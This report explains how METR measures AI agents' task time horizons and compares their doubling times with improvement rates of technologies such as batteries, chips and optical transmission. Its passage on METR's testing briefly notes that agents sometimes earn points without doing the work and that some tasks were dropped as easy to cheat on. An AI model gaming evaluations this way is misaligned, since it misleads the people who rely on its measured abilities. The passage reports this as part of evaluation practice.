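# The Doubling Time of AI Agent Task Horizons Compared with Technology Improvement Rates

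## What a time horizon and an improvement rate are

METR is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. AI agents are AI models with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that let them work through a task in many steps. METR measures how long a task these agents can complete, counting a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it. In March 2025, METR announced that this length was doubling about every seven months and described the trend as a kind of "Moore's Law for AI agents" (METR, 2025).

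In 1965 Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals, a pattern now called Moore's law. Researchers of technical change have compiled yearly improvement rates for dozens of technologies, including batteries, electric motors, medical scanners and optical communication. They find roughly exponential growth in each, at very different speeds. Comparing AI task horizons with these technologies raises the questions of whether a doubling every seven months is exceptional or only near the top of the list, and whether a measure in units of human working time belongs on the list.

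The answers affect how far anyone should trust the trend to continue. If other technologies have kept up a similar pace for decades, forecasters have some precedent for extending METR's trend. Otherwise, they need a stronger argument. METR's researchers extended it in their original paper, and projected that AI systems would be able to handle a month of human work at some point between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A New York Times article that The Indian Express ran as *How do you measure an AI boom?* compared METR's chart with Moore's, and described hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres and chips in the hope that the trend would continue.

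### Time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the example of GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, which has a time horizon of about four minutes. On a task that takes a person four minutes, such as looking up a fact on Google, GPT-4 working alone succeeds about half the time. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

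METR's tasks mostly come from software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, lists one that takes a skilled person 56 minutes, in which a programmer works out the rules for converting one data format to another and writes a script to do it. A harder one, speeding up a trading simulation thirtyfold on a graphics chip, takes eight hours. METR times people on such tasks, has agents attempt the same ones, and fits a curve that relates each agent's success rate to the human times.

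METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures tasks by length on the grounds that agents seem to fail more because they cannot string many steps together than because they lack the skill for any single step. The best models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people under four minutes and less than a tenth of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours. Length separates what those models could do from what they could not, in a unit everybody understands.

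People also often mistake a time horizon for the length of time an agent can run unattended, a misreading that comes first in the list of questions in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In a later METR note, one of the paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for only twenty or thirty minutes on a two-hour task. An agent that works all night on something a person could do in ten minutes has not shown that it can do long tasks.

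"Serial" excludes tasks that are long only because they combine many short, independent ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could take one each and finish within the hour. The long tasks it has in mind resemble debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

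An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks because it solves some of them on every attempt, some on none, and others on only some attempts. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded on every attempt at roughly a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

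A time horizon also depends on whose time is measured. METR times professionals who have about five years' experience on average but, like a new hire or freelancer, no prior knowledge of the project. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The same agent would therefore have a much shorter horizon in maintainer hours than in contractor hours.

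### Figure of merit, technology domain and improvement rate

The counterpart of task length for a physical technology is a figure of merit, a number for how well the technology does its job, usually output per unit of cost, mass, volume or energy. One figure of merit for a battery is the energy it stores per kilogram. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, use intensive measures, which size alone cannot raise. Two identical batteries store twice the energy of one but also weigh twice as much, so the energy per kilogram is the same. METR's rule about the thousand maths problems similarly stops an agent's score from rising merely because the agent does more of the same.

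A figure of merit belongs to a technology domain, which is a group of inventions that serve one function using one body of knowledge. Batteries, capacitors and flywheels all store energy, but researchers treat them as three domains because batteries use chemical reactions, capacitors use an electric field and flywheels use a spinning mass. Domains that serve the same function can improve at different rates. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017), a study of crop yields, reproduces a table of 28 domains for comparison, in which capacitors improve about twice as fast as batteries.

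The improvement rate is the number k in the formula

Q(t) = Q₀ × exp(k × (t − t₀)),

where Q(t) is the figure of merit in year t, Q₀ is its value in the starting year t₀, and exp is the exponential function. Barry and colleagues' table gives k = 0.07 for batteries. Suppose that a battery stores 100 watt-hours per kilogram in the starting year. At that rate the best battery stores about 107 a year later and about 201 after ten years.

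One number can sum up decades of progress only if growth is close to exponential. Singh and colleagues conclude from studies going back to 1965 that performance follows a random walk around an exponential, meaning that the yearly gain varies by chance but has a constant average. They call this regularity the Generalized Moore's Law. It holds for the record performance in a domain as a whole. A single product or company often follows an S-shaped curve and flattens out, while something newer takes the record. METR similarly plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

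### From doubling time to annual factor and k

The two groups of researchers fit the same kind of line. If Q grows as in the formula above, the natural logarithm of Q rises in a straight line whose slope is k. Kwa and colleagues regress the logarithm of the time horizon on release date, so with natural logarithms and time in years, the slope of their line is also k. METR prefers to report the doubling time, T, and researchers of technical change prefer k, but either number determines the other. A quantity has doubled when exp(k × T) = 2, and from this it follows that

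k = ln 2 / T, and annual factor = exp(k) = 2^(1/T),

with T in years and ln 2 equal to about 0.693. The annual factor is the number by which the quantity multiplies in one year.

A doubling time of seven months, or 0.583 years, gives an annual factor of 2^(12/7), about 3.3, or a yearly rise of about 230%. The corresponding k is 0.693 / 0.583, or about 1.19. Kwa and colleagues' unrounded estimate of 207 days gives a factor of 3.4 and a k of 1.22, so the rounding makes little difference. Other doubling times convert as follows.

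| Doubling time | Annual factor | Rise per year | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.07 | 7% | 0.07 |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 41% | 0.35 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 228% | 1.19 |
| 4 months | 8 | 700% | 2.08 |
| 3 months | 16 | 1,500% | 2.77 |

Small differences in doubling time become large differences in the annual factor. In 2025 METR was fairly confident that the rate was between one and four doublings a year, which is an annual factor between 2 (k = 0.69) and 16 (k = 2.77). Accounts of Moore's law also differ. The Indian Express article gives a doubling roughly every year, while Barry and colleagues give one every two years. METR's seven-month trend has a k about 1.7 times that of Moore's law with yearly doubling and 3.4 times that with two-yearly doubling.

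Changing the unit of measurement doesn't change k, but changing the quantity measured can. The horizon takes seven months to double whether METR counts in minutes or hours, which makes it tempting to compare rates for very different things. But if the side of a square grows by 10% a year, its area grows by 21%, so k is 0.095 for the side and 0.19 for the area, even though both describe the same square.

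METR had a related problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair jobs from open-source software projects. Using the time estimates supplied with the jobs, it found a doubling time of under three months, which means an annual factor above 16 and a k above 2.77. METR suspects that the estimates are partly responsible, because they left out the time a person needs to get to know the code. That time is a larger share of a short job than of a long one, so leaving it out shortens the short jobs proportionally more. The same jobs then span a wider range of lengths, and agents that move up through them appear to improve faster.

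### What "65% a year" means

Improvement rates given as percentages can also be misread. Growth of 65% a year ordinarily means multiplication by 1.65 each year, as with compound interest, but researchers of technical change often report the exponent k itself as a percentage. Barry and colleagues, for example, describe a fitted exponent of 0.012 for the yield of hybrid corn as an improvement of 1.2% a year. The difference is negligible at that size, because exp(0.012) is 1.0121. Their table also lists 65.1% for optical information transmission, the sending of data as light. Here k is 0.651, so the annual factor is exp(0.651), or 1.92, and the doubling time is about 13 months. A reader who takes the entry for a compounded percentage gets a factor of 1.65 and a doubling time of almost 17 months.

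A compounded yearly rise r equals exp(k) − 1, and k equals ln(1 + r). The two are nearly equal when k is small. The gap grows at first as roughly k²/2, and at METR's speed it can change a ranking. A seven-month doubling is a compounded rise of 228% a year. Singh and colleagues use patents to estimate rates for 1,757 domains, and the fastest, a kind of network-management software, is listed at 228.8% a year. The rate in their formula is the exponent, so if 228.8% means k = 2.288, the software domain multiplies by about 9.9 a year, against 3.3 for the time horizon, whose k is about half as large. Every rate from here on therefore appears both as an annual factor and as k.

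Even with consistent units, METR's time horizon may not be the right kind of quantity to rank alongside other technologies. One view is that it can join the list as it stands, because k is a rate per year regardless of what is growing. Opponents reply that human time is not a physical quantity and so doesn't belong there. They can cite Nguyen and Fithian, whose statistical fit implies that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An intermediate position is to convert the horizon into something closer to an engineering measure, such as the chance of failure per hour of task, and rank the rate at which that improves.

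## How the doubling time is measured and what it is now

The comparison depends on the doubling time of AI agents' time horizons, for which METR has published several estimates. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days, which is 3.4-fold growth a year, while METR estimates 89 days for models released since 2024, which is 17-fold growth a year. The difference is large enough to move AI a long way up or down a ranking of technologies by improvement rate. Most of it comes from the choice of years and a smaller part from the choice of tasks.

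### Tasks and human times

METR's original task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. Ninety-seven were software tasks, mostly from a collection named HCAST, that take people from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and METR counts each as eight hours long. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66 to test models from before 2023, whose horizons were under a minute. These are single steps of a programmer's work, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, and they take people one to 30 seconds.

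METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. For TH1 it collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People nearly always finished the very short tasks (236 of 249 attempts) but succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. The geometric mean suits the later steps, which all use the logarithm of time, because its logarithm is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the times. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no timings and used its researchers' estimates.

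### Success rates and the fitted curve

To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and passes the results of each action back to it. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small practice set of tasks, then run every task in the main set several times independently. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got the points without doing the work or ran out of budget. Testing one model usually takes a week or two.

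METR scores each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets a pass mark at the level of human performance. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score that people reach after seven to nine hours. Many tasks also come in families of close variants, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine therefore counts three times as much as a task with no variants, instead of nine times.

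METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

logit(p) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the time in minutes a human takes to do a task, p is the agent's chance of success on it, and logit(p) is the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds fall by b each time the task length doubles. At p = 50% the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is h = 2^(a/b). Kwa and colleagues write the same curve in terms of h, with a steepness β in place of b.

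An agent with b = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is 1.386. The agent reaches those odds on tasks 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter than 60 minutes, and 2^2.31 is about 5. The agent has a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 14% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of b between about 0.54 and 0.69.

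The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy tasks and the hard tasks separately. In a January post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) notes that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at tasks near its 20% horizon, since extra successes on very long tasks flatten the whole curve. If b in the example drops to 0.5 while the 50% horizon stays at 60 minutes, the 80% horizon shrinks from 12 minutes to 9, although the agent has not become worse at anything. METR describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought and says that a more flexible curve would be better. Agreement between the 50% and 80% trends is therefore weaker support than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

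The formula also makes the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian drop in their own fit. Kwa and colleagues found that a straight line fit TH1 fairly well, but success rates fell abruptly at about one minute, where the tasks they wrote end and the HCAST tasks begin.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to regress the logarithm of the horizon on release date, using only models that were at the frontier when they came out. In the 2025 paper, the horizons range from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3, released in April 2025. That is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or one every 193 days. The regression, which also uses the models in between, gives a doubling time of 207 days.

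Kwa and colleagues estimated the error bars with a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on random redraws of the data. They redrew the task families, the tasks within each family and the runs on each task 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting doubling times lay between 166 and 240 days, equivalent to growth by factors of 4.6 and 2.9 per year.

The horizon of any single model is much less certain than this slope. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, the measured horizons of all the models will be too high, which raises the line but leaves its slope roughly unchanged.

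The slope in the paper changed little with different task weights, a different regression method or different fitting settings. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, which also supports the slope, though only weakly, for the reason above. Without the 66 very short tasks, the rate for 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than for the whole period.

There were already signs of acceleration. The o3 model was further above the long-run trend line than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006). The doubling time was 143 days for the 2024 models alone, and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, an external set of software repair tasks whose time estimates METR distrusts.

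### How a new suite changed the trend

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It removed 15 tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and added 73 from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks, bringing the total to 228. It also revised the description or the human time of 53 others. The number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK's AI Security Institute.

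METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. It gave doubling times for three periods:

- For the whole series since 2019, the doubling time was 196.5 days, against 195.8 under TH1. The oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, have no TH1.1 results, so METR used their TH1 horizons.
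- For models released since 2023, it was 131 days, against 165.
- For models released since 2024, it was 89 days, against 109.

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under the new suite, but that figure is the approximate reduction in doubling time. The growth rate k rises 26%, from 1.53 to 1.94.

The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days because the estimated horizons of early models fell and those of later models rose, so the horizon doubles more times over the same period. The estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimates rose by 29% for o3, 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model that had the longest horizon at the time.

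For example, switching from TH1 to TH1.1 lowered the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, from 289 to 320 minutes. The gap between them grew from 5.7 to 6.5 doublings. Because the models were released 986 days apart, the implied doubling time fell from 172 to 151 days. The regression's doubling time changed more because the horizons of models released between these two, such as GPT-5, also shifted.

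The lower GPT-4 horizons made growth before 2023 look slower, because the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was now smaller. This helps explain why the doubling time for the whole series hardly changed. METR found the new whole-series trend slightly less straight than the old one.

The change of software explains little of this. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs and got nearly identical horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR's explanation is that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It added tasks as they became ready, without a strict rule about what the suite should represent, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity from TH1.

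METR notes that the new estimate of 131 days lies inside the old estimate's 95% interval, 129 to 211 days. But that interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept most of the TH1 tasks. The old estimate of 165 days also lies just outside the new interval, 107 to 161 days. Changing only some of the tasks thus moved the estimate about as much as METR would expect from replacing all of them, so the choice of tasks deserves at least as much weight as the published error bars.

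In March 2026 METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularization, a term in the curve fit that discourages extreme values. Fixing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Taking the full 20% off Claude Opus 4.5's horizon and leaving GPT-4's unchanged would lengthen the doubling time between them from 151 to 159 days. The TH1.1 doubling times predate this correction, so they are probably a few per cent too short.

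### Why the longest horizons are unstable

Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1 have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. In TH1, 6 of the 14 long tasks had measured times, so almost all the long tasks added since then have estimated ones. The time needed to measure them is probably a large part of the reason. Each attempt at an eight-hour task takes a professional a full working day, and about half of the attempts on METR's longer tasks failed. At that success rate, three successful timings for each of 31 eight-hour tasks would take about 186 working days, and many of the tasks are presumably longer than eight hours.

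METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than an agent's 50% point to locate it, so long tasks matter most for the best models. When an agent solves nearly everything in the suite, its 50% point lies among the few longest tasks or beyond them, and METR has to extend the curve to reach it. The estimate then depends heavily on the curve's slope.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and METR has almost no tasks longer than that to test it on. The agent's estimated 50% horizon is 40 hours if the slope b is 0.6, 32 hours if b is 0.7, and 55 hours if b is 0.5. A few successes or failures on the longest tasks can change b by 0.1.

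METR's published intervals widen accordingly. For Claude Opus 4.5 under TH1, the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate. The additional long tasks in TH1.1 brought this down to 2.3 times. The interval widened again for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cotra (2026), a METR employee, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12 hours literally, and called the suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve almost all of it. In January 2026 she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. The 12-hour estimate came within two months, and she concluded that her forecast had been too conservative despite the noise. However, the lower end of the interval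 is about the same as the five hours that METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, so the interval alone is consistent with anything from no gain to a twelvefold one.

METR staff said the same in public. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. In May 2026, on the day it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1.

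Saturation affects the doubling time, though less than it affects single horizons. The most recent model is at the end of the fitted line, where an error changes the slope most, especially when the window is short. If that model's horizon is too high by a factor of two, that adds one doubling, which matters little among the eleven or twelve since 2019 but a good deal among the six or so since 2024. Part of the difference between 196 and 89 days may therefore be noise in the newest measurements, although TH1 also gave a faster rate for recent years, when the best models were still well inside its range.

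### TH2

On 20 November 2026 METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a larger task suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse.

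The new doubling time is about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal takes the figure from the technology news site The Information and gives neither an uncertainty interval nor the period it covers. Faisal also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A time horizon of one working week for Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, fits the earlier trend. If a working week means 40 hours, the record rose from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. The calculation combines results from two task suites and starts from the very noisy estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so it supports a doubling time of a few months but not a more precise figure.

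Whether a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is an acceleration depends on which earlier figure it is compared with. Faisal and Newsroom America both describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to TH1.1's 131 days for models since 2023. The new figure is shorter than that, longer than TH1.1's 89 days for models since 2024, and almost the same as TH1's 109 days for the same period. Only a comparison over the same release dates could show a change of pace.

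TH2 extends the range of the suite, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates. As METR needs longer tasks, it becomes less practical to have several professionals complete each one, and the upper part of the scale depends more on somebody's judgement of how long the work would take.

### How much the human times matter

METR's error bars leave this problem out because its bootstrap resamples tasks and runs but treats each task's human time as exactly known, whether it comes from several successful attempts, one, or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and doubling times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November.

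The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A change of that size would keep TH1.1's estimate of 131 days between about 118 and 144 days. METR's change from TH1 to TH1.1 had a larger effect.

The horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider once ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes could then be anywhere from about two and a quarter to 12 hours.

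METR's geometric mean also leaves out failed human attempts, even though someone who gives up after ten hours would need more than ten hours to finish the task. When ErnestScribbler included these attempts, the estimated task lengths increased and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

An error that multiplies every human time by the same constant acts like a change of unit, so it shifts the horizons and leaves the doubling time alone. The line tilts only if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose the true time is

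t_true = c × t_METR^g,

where c is the constant error and g is a number that stretches the scale of lengths if it is above 1 and compresses it if it is below 1. The true value of k is then g times the measured one, and the true doubling time is the measured one divided by g. The constant c drops out.

ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a length-dependent bias that the available data can't test. If so, METR's times for long tasks are too short relative to its times for short ones, which corresponds to a g above 1, and the true trend is faster than the published one.

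If the people who timed the eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who timed the four-minute ones, and the difference grows evenly in between, the doubling time would be about 114 days instead of 131. Four minutes and eight hours are 6.9 doublings apart, and correcting for the difference in speed would make the distance 7.9 doublings. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data that would show whether these groups' speeds differ.

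The true doubling time is shorter than the published one if METR's time estimates for its longest tasks are too low, and longer if they are too high. TH1.1's long group has only five timed tasks, too few to rule out either error. In TH2, most times are estimates, so this uncertainty affects more of the scale.

The reanalysis is a pseudonymous forum post, and its author says AI wrote practically all of the code, but the code is public and others can check it. The post's main result agrees with Kwa and colleagues' 2025 argument that shared errors shift the trend line without changing its slope much. Both arguments cover errors that are common to all tasks or random between them, but not errors that change steadily with task length.

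### The published doubling times

The table gives each doubling time with its annual factor and k. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, included where the source gives one. The TH1.1 and TH2 rows are METR's current estimates, and the TH1 rows are included to show how changing the tasks affects the doubling time over the same years. All rows except one are for 50% horizons.

The intervals are wide when converted to annual growth. For TH1.1 since 2023, the interval of 107 to 161 days corresponds to an annual growth factor between 4.8 and 10.7, or a k between 1.57 and 2.37. The figures for the period since 2024 have no published interval, and they are based on the fewest models and on the part of the suite where human times are least certain. The estimates for the whole period since 2019 agree closely, at a factor of 3.4 to 3.6 a year.

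| Suite | Models released | Doubling time | Annual factor | k | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 | 1.22 | Kwa and colleagues |
| TH1, 80% horizon | 2019 to early 2025 | 204 days | 3.5 | 1.24 | Kwa and colleagues |
| TH1 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 | 1.29 | METR |
| TH1.1, with TH1 values before 2023 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196.5 days | 3.6 | 1.29 | METR |
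| TH1 | 2023 to late 2025 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 | 1.53 | METR |
| TH1.1 | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 | 1.94 | METR |
| TH1 | 2024 to late 2025 | 109 days | 10.2 | 2.32 | METR |
| TH1.1 | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | 17.4 | 2.86 | METR |
| TH2 | Period not stated, up to late 2026 | 3.6 months | 10.1 | 2.31 | Faisal, from The Information |

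## What the compiled datasets of improvement rates contain

AI time horizons grow with a k of about 1.2 to 2.9, depending on the period and the tasks. The technology improvement rates to compare with this come from a few compilations. Christopher Magee and his colleagues at MIT collected performance records for 30 technology domains, and a group centred on the Santa Fe Institute and Oxford collected the costs of more than 60 products. John Lienhard, a mechanical engineer, compiled 14 records that go back as far as 1400. Singh and colleagues produced the longest list, which covers 1,757 domains, but they predicted its rates from patents.

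The compilers measured different things over different years, and one technology can improve almost three times as fast in one dataset as in another.

### How researchers choose a figure of merit

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, build a figure of merit from the function a technology performs and the factors that determine whether people buy it. Solar panels produce power and buyers care about their price, so the figure of merit is watts per dollar. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, describe the usual form as output divided by price or another constraint, such as volume. The constraint is something users have a limited amount of, and dividing by it means that higher spending doesn't count as better technology.

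Some evidence suggests that these figures track what buyers want. Woo and Magee compared the improvement rates of technologies with how quickly 18 products built on them, including cars, refrigerators and personal computers, spread through the United States. Products built on faster-improving technologies spread faster. The technologies kept improving at the same pace after the products' spread had slowed, which suggests that the spread slowed because the market was saturated.

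The choice of figure affects k. Many figures of merit combine several quantities, and the growth rates of those quantities add up. If Q = A × B / C, then

ln Q = ln A + ln B − ln C, and so k(Q) = k(A) + k(B) − k(C).

The metric for optical information transmission is bandwidth times distance per dollar, so its improvement rate k is the growth rate of bandwidth, plus that of distance, plus the rate at which cost falls. The metric for industrial 3D printing is printing speed times build volume, divided by layer thickness, machine size and cost, so its k adds five trends. The metric for batteries is energy per kilogram, so its k adds only two. Some domains rank high partly because their metrics contain more quantities that were improving.

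Several of the measures aren't divided by a constraint such as cost. Magee's group measures wireless transmission in kilobits per second, electronic computation in calculations per second, and aircraft in passengers times miles per hour. A larger aircraft scores higher on the last of these even if it isn't a better aircraft. METR's time horizon is similar, since METR doesn't divide it by the cost of running the agent.

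Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, leaves out measures of size such as the capacity of turbines, the height of buildings and the length of ships, on the grounds that engineers have little motive to increase size for its own sake. He keeps the depth of drilled wells, because people drill deeper to find more oil. He also accepts only measures that human ingenuity can go on improving, and he stops tracking a technology when it reaches a physical limit. His record of the steam power plant ends around 1850 because its thermal efficiency was approaching its thermodynamic limit.

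Lienhard's record of low temperatures shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Between 1860 and 1932, the coldest temperature that laboratories could reach fell from 233 kelvin to 0.7 kelvin. Lienhard measures progress by the inverse of the temperature minus the inverse of room temperature. That figure rose about 1,500-fold, which is a k of 0.10 or an annual factor of 1.11. If he had counted degrees below room temperature, the figure would have risen from 65 to 297 and could never have passed 298. Its k would have been only 0.02 (annual factor 1.02), about a fifth as large. He preferred the inverse because it is more fundamental to thermodynamics and has no upper bound.

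### The 30 measured domains

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) covers 28 domains and reports a good exponential fit between performance and time in every one. Subarna Basnet later added permanent magnets, and Barry and colleagues added hybrid corn. Triulzi and Magee published the full collection of 398 observations in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (2020). The oldest series, on sending information by electrical cable, begins in 1858, and the newest, on corn, ends in 2015.

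The MIT researchers fit each domain's k using only record-breaking values. If a series is long enough, they also limit it to points after 1976, to match the years their patent data covers.

The percentages in these datasets are exponents. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) defines the rate as the slope of ln Q against time and reports measured rates of 3% to 65% a year. Its result for computer processors confirms that the logarithm is natural. The rate, k = 0.363, means that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 1.9 years, close to the two-year version of Moore's law. With base-ten logarithms, the same slope would mean a doubling every ten months.

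The table gives 11 of the 30 domains, from the fastest to the slowest.

| Domain | Figure of merit | Years of data | k | Annual factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical information transmission | kilobits per second × km per dollar | 1988–2002 | 0.651 | 1.92 | 13 months |
| Wireless transmission | kilobits per second | 1970–2009 | 0.504 | 1.66 | 1.4 years |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | resolution per second per dollar | 1980–2006 | 0.475 | 1.61 | 1.5 years |
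| Memory chips | transistors per chip | 1959–2007 | 0.432 | 1.54 | 1.6 years |
| Processors | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 0.363 | 1.44 | 1.9 years |
| Photolithography | area per hour over accuracy | 1962–1986 | 0.240 | 1.27 | 2.9 years |
| Electrical power transmission | watts × km | 1889–1983 | 0.149 | 1.16 | 4.7 years |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 0.095 | 1.10 | 7.3 years |
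| Batteries | watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 1.07 | 9.9 years |
| Electric motors | watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 0.031 | 1.03 | 22 years |
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 0.012 | 1.01 | 58 years |

Optical transmission is the fastest measured domain and hybrid corn the slowest. Without the two later additions, the slowest is the electric motor, at 0.031. The median rate for the 30 domains is about 0.15, which is equivalent to improving by a factor of 1.16 each year, or doubling every 4.7 years.

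Seventeen domains have a k of 0.156 or less, 13 have a k of 0.24 or more, and none fall in between. Ten of the 13 fast domains, including medical scanners and genome sequencing, store, send, process or acquire information. Among the 17 slow domains, only electrical transmission and camera sensitivity do. The other 15 convert or store energy, move people, cut metal or grow crops.

Basnet and Magee propose a model to explain the spread. In it, inventors everywhere combine existing ideas into new ones, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially, but domains differ in how easily their devices can absorb new ideas. If a device's parts interact strongly, changing one forces changes to others. Domains also differ in how much performance improves when designers change a dimension, for example by making a component smaller. Energy devices have many interactions because their parts must match one another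 to pass on power efficiently, and the devices produce waste heat. Information devices are easier to divide into independent modules. The model fits the pattern, but Basnet and Magee built it to account for rates they already knew, and they call for independent tests of its other predictions.

The fits look very good, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) of at least 0.73 in every domain and above 0.9 in most. This is partly because the method uses a series of records, which can only go up. Some series are also very short. Fuel cells have an R² of 0.99 on five data points, too few to show a change of pace unless it were drastic. Among the fast domains, memory chips have the best support, with 20 data points over 48 years.

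The researchers chose domains for which they could find long performance records in credible sources, so the 30 aren't a random sample of technology. They account for less than 15% of US patents, according to the MIT News article *A comprehensive study of technological change*, and none of them is software.

### The cost series

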